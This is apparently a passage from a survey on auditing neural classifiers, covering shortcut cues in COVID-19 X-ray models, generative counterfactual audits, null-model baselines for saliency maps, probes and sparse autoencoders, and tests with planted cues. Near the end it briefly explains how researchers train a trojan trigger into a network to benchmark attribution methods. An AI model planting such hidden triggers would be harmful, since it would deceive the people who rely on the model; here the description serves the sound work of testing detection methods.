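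| Change | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image's marker placed on the negative image | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image's marker placed on the positive image | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

This is much stronger evidence than the generated images, because the lungs stayed the same. The swap changed the marker's appearance, but both X-rays had a marker before and after it, so the presence of a marker cannot explain the effect either. The main limitation is that each row describes a single example, so the table doesn't show the average size of the effect.

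Testing at a second hospital would not catch every cue of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease itself.

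The researchers favour better data as the remedy. Janizek told Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* that collecting it had made a large difference. If every hospital contributes both positive and negative cases, a hospital's style of marker no longer reveals the diagnosis.

### Asking experts what changed

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes. They used generative AI to edit images so that each classifier's prediction changed. They then asked dermatologists to identify the features that differed, because many changes in medical images require expertise to interpret.

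The dermatologists found that the classifiers responded to pigment patterns in the lesion, which doctors also use. The classifiers also responded to changes in the texture of the surrounding skin and in the colour balance of the photograph, neither of which should affect the diagnosis. An investigator can easily test the effect of colour balance by changing it with ordinary photo software and leaving the lesion alone.

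In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the changes before showing them to experts. They trained a generator together with each classifier, found the individual attributes that most affected the classifier's output, and varied them one at a time. A panel with medical and social expertise then discussed what each attribute might be. The study covered eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and outer eye.

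Many of the attributes were known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart or types of cataract. Others were cues, such as underexposure in X-rays, which made one classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, and eye makeup, which made another more likely to predict low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Women have lower haemoglobin than men on average, so makeup may have been a cue for sex. The panel also discussed differences between men's and women's retinas that earlier research had not described.

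Lang and colleagues present these interpretations as hypotheses for further research, a caution that matters because experts are good at finding meaning in images. If a generator makes ten meaningless changes, and each has a 10% chance of resembling something medically plausible, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Varying one attribute at a time makes the panel's task easier, but the generator may still treat two features as a single attribute if they nearly always occur together in the training images.

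A useful control would mix in edits made for a classifier trained on shuffled labels, without telling the experts which are which. If the experts found as many plausible signs of disease in those edits as in the edits made for the original classifier, their interpretations would be weak evidence that the original classifier had learned real signs of disease.

### Realistic retinas

Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether experts could tell counterfactual images from real ones. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three retinal photographs and had to pick out the edited one. They spotted edits made with a diffusion model 36.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With edits from an older method that didn't use a generative model, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time.

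In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in 20 real and 20 edited photographs. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the edited ones, which suggests that the edits added and removed recognisable signs of disease. But the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the edited photographs extends down to about 64%. The researchers had also selected edited photographs that most participants in the first test had taken for real.

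The edits were less convincing in cross-sectional scans of the retina, where ophthalmologists did better than chance for every class. They recognised two thirds of the diseased scans that the method had edited to look healthy. The edits filled in the cavities caused by disease but often failed to restore the retina's normal thickness.

The more serious difficulty for an audit is that the visible lesions depended on a second classifier. When Ilanchezian and colleagues guided the diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, edits towards disease barely changed the photograph. Clear lesions appeared only when they used a second one trained to resist adversarial changes. That classifier was less accurate, so their final method combined the two, adjusting the second classifier's gradient to point in roughly the same direction as the first one's.

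This suited their main purpose of making images for teaching doctors and patients. They mention auditing only as a possible use. If a hospital used the ordinary classifier, clear lesions in these images would be weak evidence that that classifier relies on lesions, because the second classifier and the diffusion model helped produce them. The barely visible edits might be closer to what the ordinary classifier responds to.

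It is also unclear why the method rarely produced the large haemorrhages typical of advanced disease. The classifiers may not have used them, or the diffusion model may have been trained on too few examples to generate them.

### Edits that change more than people can see

An edit can change features that a classifier uses, beyond the one it was meant to change, without experts noticing. *Non-contrast CT synthesis using patch-based cycle-consistent generative adversarial network* describes an attempt to remove the effect of contrast dye, which makes blood vessels brighter, from CT scans of COVID-19 patients. Experts could not reliably tell the edited scans from real ones and hardly agreed with each other about which were which. Yet numerical measurements of the scans had shifted markedly, and classifiers performed worse on them.

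Where researchers know how a disease changes an image, they can compare the edits with those changes instead. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026), a survey, describes a method that raises or lowers a classifier's confidence by adding disease patterns to brain scans or removing them. The edited patterns correlated strongly with the true ones. This confirms that the edits resemble the disease, but it could fail to reveal a small additional change, such as a faint texture left by the generator.

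The most direct way to separate the effects of several changes is to apply them separately and in combination. If an edited X-ray differs from the original in its marker, borders and lungs, an investigator can make all eight combinations of old and new and run the classifier on each. Comparing the scores shows the effect of each change and whether two changes matter only together. Pasting regions leaves visible seams, so the investigator should also paste regions from other X-rays of the same class. If these regions raise the score as much, the seams may be responsible.

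## Comparing a detector with one that has learned nothing

A null model is a comparison detector or network with the learning removed, for example by replacing the trained weights with random ones. Suppose researchers audit a trained network and find face detectors. If they also find face detectors when they run the same audit on networks with random weights, the first result is not evidence that training produced them.

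How strongly a finding supports learning depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{the detector has learned the content})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{the detector has learned nothing})}.$$

A null model gives an estimate of this ratio's denominator. If the ratio is close to 1, the trained detector may still have learned the content, but this audit can't show it.

### The dead salmon

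The best-known example is a brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). The researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They then tested each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume, for a change in signal while the photographs were on display. At a threshold of P < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

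With that many tests, chance alone produces about eight false positives on average. Bennett and colleagues had also required at least three adjacent voxels. This kind of rule, which many researchers relied on, is a weak safeguard because neighbouring voxels have correlated signals and the usual processing blurs them further, so false positives tend to clump. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds. In the full paper of the same title, they reported that about a quarter of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* had made no such correction.

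Scanning a dead fish checks the whole analysis at once, without requiring a theory of which step might fail. Correcting for the number of tests was enough in the fish study, but it often isn't with neural networks, because random networks can produce large, real effects.

### Saliency maps from random weights

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for making these maps against two null models. For the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down. For the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This second network does no better than guessing on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a normally trained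 network if the maps explain what a classifier has learned about its classes.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | Map looks similar, but its signs change |
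| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference | Map looks similar, but its signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Takes the gradient but drops negative values at each ReLU | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by guided backpropagation | Almost none |

The results in the middle rows are mixed because a black pixel has the value zero, so its product with the gradient is zero whatever the weights are. A map of a white digit on a black background therefore shows the digit even if the network is random. Random weights do scramble the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from before and after randomisation stayed correlated if they ignored the signs, but if they kept them, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised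 the top layers.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which has no training and no access to the classifier. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. People who judge a saliency map by eye are likely to approve of it because it outlines the object, but an edge detector can produce that outline from the image alone.

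Researchers have since applied the same tests to other systems, including object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the layer-by-layer test on a new image classifier, found that randomising the weights greatly changed its maps, and concluded that the maps show what the model really responds to. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula in the weights would also produce a completely different map after randomisation. Passing the test rules out only one kind of failure, though failing it is still a good reason to reject a method.

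### Control tasks for probes

A linear probe raises a further problem, because the probe itself learns. If it predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations, the model may have worked out the grammar, or the probe may have memorised which words are usually verbs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure the second possibility by randomising the task:

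1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might become a noun and "the" a verb.
2. Label every occurrence of a word in the text with that word's random label.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on held-out text.

The control task's labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If two probes tag 97% of words correctly but score 95% and 70% on the control task, their selectivities are 2 and 27 percentage points. The first probe's success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model.

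Probes on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, tagged parts of speech about as accurately as probes on a random representation, but they had much higher selectivity, so they depended less on memorising words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the layer contributed nothing. Hewitt and Liang also found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

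Control tasks have drawn two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the control task trivial. A probe that memorises every training word, and guesses the most common label for new ones, has an accuracy of

$$1 - o\,(1-m),$$

where $o$ is the share of test words that did not appear in training and $m$ is the share of test labels that are the most common one. With $o = 5\%$ and $m = 15\%$, that is about 96%.

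*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task comes only from the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. The trained model's activations had made words easier to tell apart, so selectivity can penalise a representation for preserving useful information. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that doesn't use a control task: the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. By this measure, a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule does worse than one that finds the labels easily, even if both end up equally accurate.

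### Random networks as a baseline for probes

The alternative is to keep the real task and randomise the network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this for three probing experiments, each comparing a trained language model with 100 randomised copies.

| What the probe predicts | Language model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
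| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Far better | The final layers are better |

A correction for multiple tests would not have changed the sentiment result, because the advantage over guessing was large. That advantage came from the words themselves, since even a random network gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and a probe can learn from labelled reviews which is which. BERT's layers may still add something even though they did not beat the random copies, and the later layers did show a rising trend.

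In the experiment on places, Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this figure to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. Much of the model's "map of the world" was therefore already in the embeddings. The embeddings were also trained, so this comparison shows only what the layers add, not everything the model has learned.

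### Face detectors in networks without training

Random weights can even produce units that look like detectors. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) tested AlexNet with random weights on greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. It counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, giving 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. It classed a unit as face-selective if the unit responded significantly more to faces than to any other class, at P < 0.001. Across 100 random networks, the average was 250 face-selective units per network, with a standard deviation of 63.

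Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. If no unit had any preference, testing each one once at the 0.001 level would give about $0.001 \times 43{,}264 \approx 43$ false positives. They found almost six times that many units that passed the test, but we can't tell from either number whether the preference is real.

The true chance rate is probably well below 0.1%, partly because a face-selective unit has to respond more to faces than to several other classes, which is a stricter criterion than a single test. In the first layer of the same networks, only 0.008% of units passed.

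Another reason is that the units are not independent. The last layer has only 256 filters, each repeated at 169 positions, and every unit was shown the same pictures. This makes units more likely to pass or fail together, though it does not change the expected number of false positives. If the units were independent, the standard deviation between networks would be about 16 instead of 63. All 100 networks were also shown the same pictures, so a quirk of the chosen faces could have raised the count in all of them.

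Testing the selected units on new pictures is better than relying on a statistical correction. Baek and colleagues showed the units faces from four other sets, including photographs from earlier monkey experiments and computer-generated heads. The units still responded more to faces than to other objects, and they responded less when the researchers scrambled the faces or kept only their texture. The preference is therefore real, even though training didn't produce it. Faces differ in shape from chairs, so almost any function of an image will respond differently to the two, and among thousands of random functions some will favour faces.

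Untrained networks also had units selective for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the effect is not limited to faces. These units were more common for classes whose images formed a tight cluster in the network's responses. Classes with tight clusters tended to be objects with simple shapes.

An auditor who counts face-selective units in a trained network should therefore compare the count with those from random networks. If the random networks' counts follow a normal distribution, a trained network would need more than about 354 units to exceed 95% of them. Training seems to lower the count. Baek and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, on a version with almost no faces, and on a version with faces added, and all three had fewer face-selective units than untrained networks. With added faces, the remaining units were more selective and supported better face detection, so the number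 of units is a poor measure of what the network learned about faces.

### Why the preferred images looked like faces

Baek and colleagues also used reverse correlation and XDream to find the images that most strongly activated these units, and many of the results had a face-like layout. XDream's generator was trained on natural photographs, so some of the resemblance could have come from the generator. Their version of reverse correlation combined only bright and dark blobs, so any face-like layout in those images must have come from the units.

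Selection alone can explain why the units' preferred images resemble faces. A linear unit with weights $w$ gives a face $f$ the score $w \cdot f$, which stays the same if we swap $w$ and $f$. Picking random patches that score highly on a fixed template gives patches that resemble the template, so picking random weights that score highly on faces gives weights that resemble faces. Baek and colleagues measured the resemblance against the same 200 faces they had used to pick the units, so we should expect some resemblance.

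A face-like preferred image is good evidence of what a unit responds to, but little evidence of how the unit came to respond to it. If someone picked out the most face-selective units in a trained network, their preferred images would look similar whether or not training had shaped those units.

### Measures of selectivity that disagree

The count also depends heavily on how researchers define selectivity. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four common measures on a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Up to 20% of the units counted as face-selective under one measure, a ratio of average responses like the one Bardon and colleagues used for monkey neurons. No more than 3% did under any of the other three.

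Two of the measures can disagree about whether a unit is selective. The ratio index divides the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and to other objects by their sum, while $d'$ divides the same difference by the standard deviation within each group. Lado and Dobs counted a unit as selective if its ratio index was above 0.3 when they used that measure, and if its $d'$ was above 0.65 when they used $d'$. Suppose a unit averages 3 for faces and 1 for other objects, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. Its ratio index of 0.5 passes, but its $d'$ of 0.4 is too low. A unit that averages 11 for faces and 10 for other objects, with a standard deviation of 1, has a $d'$ of 1, which passes, but a ratio index of about 0.05, which is too low. The name "face-selectivity index" does not identify the formula, since Baek and colleagues use it for a version of $d'$.

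None of the measures predicted well which filters mattered for recognising faces. Lado and Dobs compared each measure's ranking with one based on lesioning, in which researchers switch off filters and see how much performance drops. The ratio index came closest, but its correlation with the lesioning ranks was only 0.29 in magnitude. Given equal numbers of filters, a classifier could identify people from the filters' activations about equally well whichever measure had chosen them.

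Agreement between the measures did distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. From the middle layers onwards, the measures ranked units more consistently in the trained network, and their agreement increased with depth only in that network. This result comes from one pair of networks, but it suggests that an auditor should report several measures and compare each with its value in random networks.

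### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Sparse autoencoders are especially prone to this problem because nobody knows in advance which latents a good one should find. Researchers often judge them by auto-interpretability scores. One language model writes a description of what makes a latent fire, and a model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other text. A high score means the predictions are accurate.

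Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on trained and random versions of models from Pythia, a family of language models. The models they tested had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They made the random versions in three ways:

- They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
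- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings.
- They used the original weights from before the first step of training.

A further control used the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared, so the network had no consistent information about which token it was reading.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents. The scoring model received a description of the latent and passages with some tokens marked, then predicted whether the latent fired on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed close to chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. The gap in scores between trained and random versions was clearer in smaller models,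 which fits an earlier finding that auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random networks with a single layer.

The descriptions may have been correct. A random network still gives each token its own consistent activation, so an SAE can find a latent that fires only on one token, such as "river". The description "fires on the word river" is then accurate and makes the latent's activations easy to predict. The noise control removes this consistency, which is why its scores fell sharply.

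Heap and colleagues separated the trained and random networks by measuring how widely each latent's firing was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

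| Network | Auto-interpretability score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random weights | Often about as high | Low, with no such rise |
| Trained, with noise for embeddings | Near chance | High in every layer |

Neither auto-interpretability scores nor entropy is enough alone, because latents that respond to a single token can score well and latents that respond to noise have high entropy. In the trained network's later layers, latents had both high scores and high entropy, as we would expect of latents that respond to a meaning expressed by many different words. But a latent that responds to a list of unrelated tokens could also have high entropy, and Heap and colleagues present entropy only as a rough indication of how abstract a latent is.

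### Synthetic data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs more directly by building data from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents per data point. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

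In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, and almost all the features those three recovered were very common.

The uneven frequencies help explain how the SAEs could reconstruct the data so well while finding so few features. Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 16. With that spread, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the activity. An SAE that finds only those can reproduce over half of the variation, and can approximate some of the rest with directions that match no real feature. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so training puts little pressure on the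 SAE to learn them. These SAEs therefore missed the kind of feature a researcher would need to detect a rare behaviour such as deception.

Rarity was not the only cause, because even when all features were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features under the same condition. This advantage may not carry over to language models, where TopK did not clearly beat its own random baselines.

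### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues left the model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder decides when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction. They trained three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and fixed, but the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. The encoder learns.
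- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that triggers each latent is random and fixed. The firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The best baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant latent predicts a concept such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

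No single baseline produced all three results. The next table gives the scores for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

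The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. These results are enough to support Korznikov and colleagues' main argument that a good score on any one of these tests does not prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. The results do not show that an SAE with random parts is as good as a trained one overall. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

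Scores also look closer than they are if we ignore what a failed method would score. Guessing gives 0.5 on sparse probing, so the trained SAE gains 0.22 over guessing and the frozen encoder gains 0.14. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it leaves other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for changing the target and 1 for leaving the rest alone, which averages to 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so probably none of them could edit anything there.

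### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose $v$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has essentially no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, which is right. But it can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any feature it likes, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have one of about 0.02. When they allowed less movement, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

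The encoder determines when a latent fires, so it matters most for what the latent detects. Both decoder baselines have fully trained encoders, so their interpretable latents may well be learned detectors. Only the frozen-encoder baseline has random detectors. It did much worse on interpretability, with about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7, though some of those had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness. Of the three null models, it is the most relevant for an auditor who wants to know whether a latent learned what to respond to, and trained SAEs beat it by a clear margin.

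### What follows from a tie

Heap and colleagues offer a reply on behalf of SAEs. A random network is not devoid of structure, because it passes on the structure of its input. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. A layer with random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sparse combination of the same features in new directions. An SAE that finds them has correctly described the random network's activations. In small simulations, random networks with ReLUs sometimes made their outputs look sparser than their inputs, so they may also add structure of their own. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

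If this is right, the tie counts against the score but not against every latent. Suppose 70% of a trained network's latents respond to single tokens and 30% to abstract ideas, all of a random network's latents respond to single tokens, and every latent scores 0.85. The two networks have the same average score, even though only the trained one has latents that respond to abstract ideas. Both research groups say their findings concern how people evaluate SAEs and do not show that SAEs learn nothing.

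If a latent for "river" would also appear in a random network, finding it in a trained one shows only that the text contains the word "river", which we already knew. A score alone is therefore not enough to show that a latent reflects something the model learned. Researchers who claim this also have to show that random networks do not contain a similar latent.

### Testing against a null

Méloux and colleagues propose to make such comparisons routine. The auditor first chooses a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, then computes it for the trained network and for $B$ randomised ones. The P-value is

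$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If 2 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the estimated p-value is $\hat p = (2+1)/(100+1) \approx 0.03$. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible P-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. That is enough for a single test at the 0.05 threshold, but correcting for multiple tests requires more networks. An auditor who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 needs at least 239 random networks before any layer could pass. For the 73,728 latents of an SAE, the same correction would require about 1.5 million. It is more practical to test one summary for the whole network, such as the number of latents that have both high scores and high entropy.

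The null has to match the claim. Méloux and colleagues list several kinds, which remove different things.

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Design of the network, input data | Training made a difference |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the embeddings contain | The layers add something |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Individual neurons matter |
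| Shuffled labels | The trained activations | The activations predict these labels |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned early on | Later training made a difference |

Choosing the wrong null can make a test meaningless. For example, a null might rotate the activations. A linear probe is just as accurate on rotated activations, because its weights can rotate with them, so no linear probe could beat this null. The same null is useful for testing a claim that one particular neuron detects faces, since rotation mixes that neuron with all the others.

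### What random networks cannot settle

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. In their example, a network has two internal parts, A and B, that each copy the input, and its output is on if either part is on. An auditor who removes B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour and concludes that A is the detector. Another auditor removes A and concludes that B is the detector. Both explanations would easily beat a random network, and we can't choose between them by preferring the simplest.

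A further intervention distinguishes between the explanations. If the auditor switches A on while the input is off, the output comes on, which the explanation based on B alone does not predict. Switching on B rules out the explanation based on A alone. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all the explanations that fit, along with the uncertainty and the null models they used.

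Some see less need for this because they expect better methods to fix the failures one by one. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity and adding random baselines, are statistical remedies, though they aren't described that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed choosing between explanations by simplicity and other virtues. Méloux and colleagues accept that this helps but say it doesn't always settle the choice, as with A and B. They also exempt exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses.

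Engineers may prefer to judge an explanation by its usefulness, for example in changing a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues share that aim but argue that tests of usefulness also need a null model. Causal editing is one such test. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE whose directions had to stay close to random ones did as well on it as a fully trained SAE.

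## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody can check whether an audit of an ordinary detector is right, because nobody knows what the detector uses. If a saliency map highlights a hospital's tag on an X-ray, the detector may rely on the tag, or the saliency method may highlight anything with sharp edges. Researchers therefore test a method by building detectors that rely on a cue they planted and checking whether the method finds it. The synthetic data with known features served the same purpose for sparse autoencoders.

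### Planting a cue

Adding a cue to the training images doesn't guarantee that a detector will use it. If researchers stamp a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer, a detector can use the watermark, but it can also still use the tumours. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in a benchmark that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds. Its makers assumed that the network relied on the background, but a network trained on those images could also do well using only the animals. Zhou and colleagues raised a similar objection to an early benchmark by Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*.

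Their remedy is to spoil the original labels:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. With two classes, a detector that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$.
2. Add the cue according to the new labels, for example by stamping a watermark on every image that is now positive.
3. Train a detector and keep it only if its accuracy is well above the limit.

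At $r = 0.5$ the original content carries no information about the label. The probability of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test images by guessing is below $10^{-40}$, so a detector that reaches it must be using the cue.

An attribution method gives each pixel or word $i$ a number $s_i$ for its importance to the output. If $C$ is the region where the cue can appear, the method's score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in C} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

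which should be close to 1. A random map would score the share of the image that $C$ covers. The region has to include places where the cue could have appeared but did not, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence about the label.

The other common method is to train a trigger, or trojan, into a network. Researchers put a chosen pattern in a small share of the training images and give those images a wrong label. The network learns to output that label when an image contains the pattern, and otherwise behaves almost normally.

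### How well attribution methods find a known cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds, with $r = 0.5$ and one of five cues: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the cue region. The best was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over many combinations of the other features. It placed 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there, so SHAP achieved about half of the possible improvement.

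SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, although an auditor can spot a conspicuous watermark without help. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, so it must have been using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the network's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different words. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. The network mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention, which may be why the weights are such a poor guide to where that information came from.

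In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the matching articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones received about 12.6%. An auditor reading these weights would have picked the wrong half slightly more often than the right one.

### Cues the auditor does not expect

Zhou and colleagues could compute their score because they knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know where to look. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images, then trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs.

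They also checked that each network had learned the cue by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measuring the percentage that switched to the cue's class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

The table shows how closely each method's maps of tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image.

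| Method | Hands: network relies on tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog photographs, the maps highlight the tag about as strongly when the network ignores it as when the network uses it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation's maps match the tag best in both cases, as we would expect, because they barely change when the network's weights are random.

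An auditor who has only untagged images is worse off, because those images contain no tag for the maps to highlight. The methods also worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the auditor supplies. It did better, detecting the tag and the stripes without false alarms, but only when the researchers named them as concepts to test.

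Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds. Warning people about possible cues lowered the median to 2 for those using TCAV and did not change it for the others. People who saw the most influential training images gave good and bad classifiers the same median of 3, so a 3 is not always a sign of suspicion.

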